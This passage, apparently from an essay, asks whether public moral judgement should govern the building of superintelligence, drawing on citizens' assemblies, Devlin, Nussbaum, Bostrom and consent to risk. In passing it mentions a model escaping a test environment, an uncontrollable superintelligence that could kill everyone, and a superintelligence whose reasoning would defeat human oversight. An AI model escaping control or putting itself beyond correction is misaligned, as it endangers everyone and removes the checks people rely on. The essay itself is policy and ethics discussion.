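Suppose an assembly of 100 approves of superintelligence by 80 votes to 20, after hearing excellent arguments. A poll the next day finds that 60% of the public are still opposed. Defenders of mini-publics would say the assembly shows what the public would think if everyone had the same opportunity to learn. That might be true, but the rest of the public haven't had that opportunity and haven't changed their minds. They also didn't elect the assembly's members and can't vote them out.

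Juries face a version of the same complaint, and most people accept their verdicts. But a jury applies an existing law to one defendant, while an assembly on AI would help make a rule for everyone. *From Clicks to Consensus* proposes "consent assemblies", in which a mini-public would give or refuse collective consent to uses of data. Someone who disliked the decision could, at least in principle, withhold their own data, whereas nobody could opt out of the dangers of an uncontrollable superintelligence.

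Ireland left the final decision to voters, with the assembly serving as an adviser. This protects the public when an assembly or a government misjudges its views. In March 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional amendments on family and care that stemmed from a later assembly's recommendations, although the government had changed the recommended wording.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to random selection and deliberation, and should focus on enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Parties, unions and churches outlast a mini-public, which disbands after a few weekends, and they can punish a government that breaks its promises, which the 150 French citizens could not do. Sparrow's proposal is fairly consistent with this criticism, since he wanted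 debate at many levels of society. A mini-public could contribute to that debate, but it would be a mistake to treat its vote as the whole public's conclusion.

### Can deliberation keep up with AI?

Ireland took about 18 months to get from the assembly's first session on abortion to the referendum. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time. Landemore therefore proposes working at three speeds. Within months, AI companies would use their own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a global constitution for AI. People would then deliberate online to correct the draft, and national assemblies, referendums and a global assembly could later ratify or replace it. She points out that Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week.

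The quick version would have the same problems that make surveys weak evidence of conscience, and its sponsor would also own the interviewer. Landemore accepts that its legitimacy would be limited. She compares the final document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court could enforce directly, though violating it damaged a state's reputation. That effect took decades to develop, and Landemore proposes the quick version because there may not be that much time.

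The slowness of assemblies should also be weighed against how decisions about AI are made now. In late September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence at the White House. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that executives and officials are making such decisions in private meetings, without a transparent process or a public vote. They acted quickly, but the result does not represent the public's judgement.

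*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 forum post, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept and to reviewing afterwards whether officials acted properly, but poorly suited to working out why a model has just escaped from a test environment. It suggests that an assembly agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, so that officials can act quickly within those limits.

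The same division of labour could apply to the pace of AI development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, compares the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, but each will settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Likewise, companies and governments might prefer a slower, safer pace if they could trust their rivals to keep to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators inspect their systems. Landemore and Tang object that these evaluators cannot reassure a rival if the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply. They want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

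Unlike the AI constitutions, this proposal is about limiting capabilities. It would still need the American and Chinese governments to respect the assembly's judgement, and members from countries that punish dissent might not feel free to contradict their own governments. An assembly couldn't inspect a data centre, but it could list in advance the dangerous abilities that should trigger a pause, and leave evaluators to check each new model against the list. Its slowness would then matter much less, as long as the dangerous ability was already on the list.

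## Should the public's moral judgement bind AI developers?

If a perfect survey found a settled public moral judgement about AI, the only question left would be whether that judgement should bind developers. The public's claim to be obeyed is strongest when it rejects superintelligence as a grave danger to itself, and much weaker when people only disapprove of what others do with AI.

### Protecting a shared morality

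In 1957 a British government committee recommended decriminalising homosexual acts between consenting adults in private, reasoning that the law should not interfere in private conduct that harmed nobody else. The judge Patrick Devlin attacked this reasoning in a 1959 lecture. He argued that no society can last without a broadly shared morality, so a society may defend its morality just as it defends its government.

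To find the limits of toleration, Devlin imagined "the man on the Clapham omnibus", an ordinary Londoner. If conduct filled this man with intolerance, indignation and disgust, even on calm reflection, Parliament could consider prohibiting it. The man didn't have to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* quotes Devlin as saying that a lawmaker must ascertain "not the true belief but the common belief".

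Devlin's argument is the most direct one for letting public conscience bind AI developers. If most people thought it degrading for machines to direct human lives, he would let a legislature act on that belief even if nobody could show any harm.

Devlin was less strict than his reputation suggests. In his view, shared disapproval gave society only a provisional right to legislate, which privacy, liberty or practical problems could outweigh. Nussbaum (2004), in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, writes that Devlin applied his conclusion to the prohibition of homosexual acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common mistake, because Devlin thought such acts immoral but tolerable. He did, though, want cruelty to animals to remain a crime.

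The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart accepted that every society needs some shared rules, such as limits on violence and a minimum of honesty. But he thought Devlin had confused this with the claim that a society is identical to its whole morality at a given moment, so that any moral change would destroy it. Devlin offered no evidence that societies had collapsed because they stopped enforcing their morals. A society's survival also isn't always worth protecting, since apartheid South Africa disintegrated and nobody has a duty to restore it.

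A supporter of a ban could reply that superintelligence might really end society. That is a good reply, but it relies on the danger instead of Devlin's argument. Hart, like John Stuart Mill, accepted that the law may prevent harm to others. *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality* points out that Hart criticised Devlin specifically on sexual morality. Sex between two men in private doesn't endanger their neighbours, whereas a company that loses control of a superintelligence might kill them. Hart's reply therefore defeats the argument for a ban based only on disapproval, but not the argument for one based on danger.

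Supporters of Mill's approach still have to decide what counts as harm. Hart was sceptical about including people's distress at other people's immorality, since any sufficiently strong disapproval would then justify a law. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who developed Mill's principle, excluded losses that involve no wrongdoing, such as a businessman's losses when a rival sells something better. This exclusion poses a problem for the objection that superintelligence would take people's jobs, since a translator who loses work to a better machine looks much like the businessman. The comparison is weaker if one company makes most human work worthless at once, because the businessman can usually find something else to sell.

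### Can revulsion be wise?

In 1997, after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, polls found overwhelming opposition to cloning people. Many opponents called the idea revolting but struggled to explain why. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, defended them. He conceded that "revulsion is not an argument", but thought that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words. He argued that we trust people's horror at incest, cannibalism and murder, for example, even when they can't fully justify it. Kass concluded that anyone who wants to dismiss widespread repugnance has the burden of showing that it is mere timidity or superstition.

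People might feel something similar about an AI system that raises a child from birth. Many would find this horrible before they could name the harm, and their first reaction might reflect something left out of a list of costs and benefits.

Nussbaum replies that most of Kass's examples involve harm to someone who hasn't consented, so we can condemn them without relying on disgust. People have also felt disgust at Jews, mixed-race couples and disabled people. Kass must either call those reactions wise or supply a test that separates good repugnance from bad. If he supplies a test, lawmakers could use it and ignore the repugnance.

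She also draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin that separate disgust from fear of danger. People will eat a poisonous mushroom once someone has removed the poison, but they refuse a sterilised cockroach. In another experiment, subjects sniffed the same substance from two vials. They usually liked the smell if they thought it was cheese and found it repellent if they thought it was faeces. Disgust depends heavily on an idea of contamination, which may have little to do with actual risk.

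In *Discussing Disgust*, an interview by Sanchez, Nussbaum says that anger at wrongdoing, fear for our safety and compassion can all be good reasons for a law, provided they survive scrutiny. The parent of a murdered child can give other people reasons to share that anger, whereas someone who finds gay men disgusting has no comparable reasons to offer.

It would be useful to ask opponents of superintelligence whether they would still object if it were safe, as people do with Rozin's cockroach but not his mushroom. Respondents to the 2025 Bryson Gillette poll who wanted superhuman AI only after proof of its safety treated it like the mushroom, so Nussbaum's criticism of disgust doesn't apply to them. Of those who never wanted it, a few may have felt about it as people feel about the cockroach, but others may have doubted that anyone could prove it safe, or feared the power it would give its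 owners. People can explain a fear of domination to each other, so an objection that remains without physical danger isn't necessarily disgust.

Repugnance can still be a useful warning. Nussbaum herself thinks it sensible to avoid milk that smells disgusting if you can't test it. Kass also gave ordinary arguments, for example that cloning would be an experiment on a child who couldn't consent. That argument would be just as good if nobody found cloning disgusting. The US bioethics commission that studied cloning in 1997 recommended a three-to-five-year ban on attempts to clone a child. A temporary ban is a reasonable response to a strong reaction that people can't yet explain, but a permanent one would need better reasons.

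### Consent to danger

A more promising argument is that nobody may expose others to grave danger without their permission. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that prominent researchers have argued that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent would be an impermissible imposition. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%. Most people would object if a stranger took a one-in-ten chance of killing them, whatever the stranger hoped to gain. Unlike Devlin's argument, which concerns what legislators may do, this one applies to developers even if no legislature has acted.

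Requiring consent from everyone affected is difficult because almost everything we do puts somebody at risk. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm could still violate a person's rights. If any probability is enough, one resident could stop everyone else in their town from driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk warns that such vetoes would create "a society of stalemates". With about eight billion people to ask, nobody could get unanimous consent even for a superintelligence that was as safe as a household appliance.

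One solution is to treat the right against risk as real but say that it can be overridden. The entry on risk suggests that fair exchange can help decide when. For example, I accept the danger from your driving because you accept the danger from mine, and we both benefit from being able to drive. More generally, a risk may be acceptable if it is part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed to it.

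This works badly for frontier AI. A farmer in Malawi can't impose a comparable danger on a developer in California, and she isn't guaranteed a share of the benefits. A company could improve its case by giving people like her an enforceable claim to the medicines or profits its system produced, but that claim couldn't compensate anyone if the system killed everyone.

*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) instead separates how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. On one application of this distinction, ordinary driving is permissible because a fatal crash usually means something has gone wrong. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, disaster would be the normal result. Their prediction is disputed, so this approach doesn't avoid the argument about how dangerous the technology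 is.

Refusing superintelligence would have victims too. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that launching it immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

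(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to about 33%.

This shows how far the prospect of a very long life can dominate an average, not that anyone should accept a 97% chance of extinction. Bostrom's later models allow for safety research and for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. They usually recommend some delay if the initial danger is substantial, but seldom more than a few years unless the danger is very high and safety research is slow. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that this was not his all-things-considered view, because the model counts only the interests of people alive today. Critics there replied that ordinary people also want their children to live well and the world to continue. Haggstrom, at 58, has more to gain from haste than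 most people, but his *Full speed ahead* calls speeding up AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

The comparison with surgery also helps Bostrom's opponents. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation would raise their life expectancy, and launching a superintelligence would impose a risk on everyone, including those who had refused it. But a ban also binds everyone, and a dying woman who would gladly take the risk could fairly complain that her neighbours had stopped someone from trying to save her. Her complaint is serious, but it is hard to see how it could entitle her to a rescue that might kill her neighbours.

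About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. Even if a superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would save lives on average if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. By the same rough calculation, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, but the delay would save an average of 800 million if it eliminated a 10% risk of extinction. The case for refusal therefore depends partly on whether people use the delay to make AI safer, since otherwise those 620 million would die without any reduction in the risk.

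Averages may also understate the case for caution. A 1-in-100,000 chance of killing fifty people causes half as many deaths on average as a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it seems reasonable to prefer the second risk. Someone who has this preference when fifty lives are at stake will probably feel it much more strongly when eight billion are.

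### Can people judge what they don't understand?

Few voters could explain how a company trains an AI model. Deliberation can teach people a lot, but most will never take part in it, so someone might prefer to leave the decision to experts.

Knowing more than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide for them, which is why even an excellent surgeon needs the patient's consent. The philosopher David Estlund calls assuming otherwise the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost gives the legal example of a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's supreme court, which let judges use a program's predictions of whether offenders would commit more crimes to inform a sentence but not to determine it.

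The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that voters' incompetence justifies restricting their political participation. His argument has some force when a moral judgement depends on a factual mistake. If people opposed a medical AI only because they wrongly believed it misdiagnosed half its patients, a government would do better to correct that mistake than to act on it.

But AI researchers are not very reliable judges of the future either, and they are also subject to framing effects. Rost reports that in one survey their median date for AI that matches human abilities moved from the mid-2050s to the late 2060s depending on the wording of the question. They still know much more than the public about how models work, but a computer science degree doesn't teach anyone to answer questions like "How much danger is a cure for cancer worth?"

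Democracies leave some important decisions to experts. Central banks set interest rates without asking voters, and this works reasonably well because elected politicians can check the results. They can see whether inflation is near its target, question the bankers in public and appoint new ones. An AI safety agency could work in a similar way for ordinary harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice. But politicians would have no measure like inflation for judging how well the agency guards against human extinction, because its record could be perfect until it approved a system that killed everyone.

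An elected legislature has a better claim to decide how much danger is acceptable. It can weigh possible cures against threats to jobs and safety, it can reverse its decisions, and voters can remove its members. However, few people choose candidates for their positions on AI, so winning an election gives a government only weak permission to let a company risk everyone's life. Legislators would have a stronger claim if they had campaigned on the question or put it to voters separately.

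Rost writes about a superintelligence that helps to govern people, not a public judging whether to build one, but his argument also affects the competence objection. He points out that theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, which lets citizens follow the rulers' reasons, assess their performance and challenge their decisions. If a superintelligence reasoned in ways that no human could follow, all of these checks would fail together.

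In that situation, experts and legislators would be almost as helpless as everyone else, so the public's ignorance would no longer be a special reason to exclude it. All human judgement would be most useful before anyone built the system. Rost allows that the machine's reasoning may be hidden only because we lack the tools to read it, in which case better tools might let people supervise the machine later.

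*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that an AI system can be safe and useful and still lack legitimacy, which depends on whether the public recognises its power as justified. This is a sensible warning to companies that expect good products to win people over. But public recognition can't prove that power is justified, since many societies have accepted kings and castes. A developer that persuaded most people to trust it would face less political opposition, but might still be wrong to go ahead.

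### Whose conscience counts?

Mill's harm principle protects only members of a "civilised community", much as the original Martens Clause referred to "civilized nations". Mill thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern peoples he considered barbarians. A government could easily exclude people without using such words, by consulting only the countries that build frontier AI or only those where polling is cheap.

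Counting everyone equally is probably the fairest rule for the risk of extinction, because an uncontrollable superintelligence would be as deadly in Kampala as in San Francisco. People's interests in the benefits differ more. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want superintelligence early, since they have less to lose and more to gain. In rich countries, a majority who are healthy could therefore refuse a technology that other people need more. But even if the technology is built, the poor may not benefit unless someone makes the developers share the gains. We don't yet know from surveys which of these considerations people in the poorest countries find more important.

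Counting everyone's judgement equally wouldn't give everyone equal influence, either. The United States and China could build superintelligence whatever the rest of the world thought, while a unanimous vote in Malawi wouldn't stop anyone from building it. Malawians' judgement is no less important morally, but claims to speak for humanity's conscience deserve suspicion when they come from countries that already have the power to decide.

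People not yet born can't answer a survey. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction would wrong people who would otherwise have existed, since they would never exist to have a complaint. If their lives count, far more is at stake than eight billion deaths, and Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays could then be justified if they reduced the risk of extinction. Future people would also lose out if a permanent ban denied them a technology that could have cured them.

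A legislature could appoint someone to argue on behalf of future generations, but nobody could check whether those generations agreed, so it is safer to leave them as much of the choice as possible. A ban that later governments can repeal does this reasonably well, unlike a superintelligence that nobody can switch off.

### Should a no count for more than a yes?

If 80% of humanity approved of building superintelligence, their consent to the danger would not cover the other 1.6 billion people. If 80% refused, the remaining fifth would be frustrated, but no developer would be putting them in new danger. A mistaken refusal is also easier to reverse than a mistaken approval, although people who could have been saved would die in the meantime.

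This is a good argument for giving refusal more weight, but it goes too far if it relies only on individual consent. If 80% can't consent for the other 20%, then 99% can't consent for the last 1%, and one resident could again stop all the traffic. Supporters of the asymmetry therefore have to accept that a large enough majority may sometimes expose a minority to danger. They can reasonably demand that the danger be small, that the minority share in the benefits, and that the decision follow a fair procedure.

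Even in this milder form, the asymmetry doesn't apply to private uses of AI, because an adult who wants a chatbot for company doesn't need her neighbours' approval.

The case for giving refusal extra weight also fails when doing nothing is more dangerous than acting, so it applies only when the existing situation is reasonably safe. Suppose a new virus has a 20% chance of killing most of humanity, and an AI system could design a vaccine but has a 1% chance of causing a comparable disaster. A majority that refused to use the system would leave the minority exposed to the larger danger.

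The case for a public refusal can also weaken over time. A five-year ban is easy to defend if researchers are learning how to control the technology. If they stop making progress and voters keep renewing the ban, it becomes permanent for everyone who dies before it ends. And if a rival country builds the same system, the ban may restrain only the more careful developer. In both cases the public would need a new reason to keep the ban, because it would no longer add much safety.

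If a superintelligence might kill everyone, a well-founded public refusal would justify a temporary limit. Public approval would not be enough by itself to justify going ahead, because a majority can consent only for itself, and the people it outvoted would still be owed evidence that the danger was small. This is a good reason for the Statement on Superintelligence to require scientific agreement on safety as well as public buy-in.
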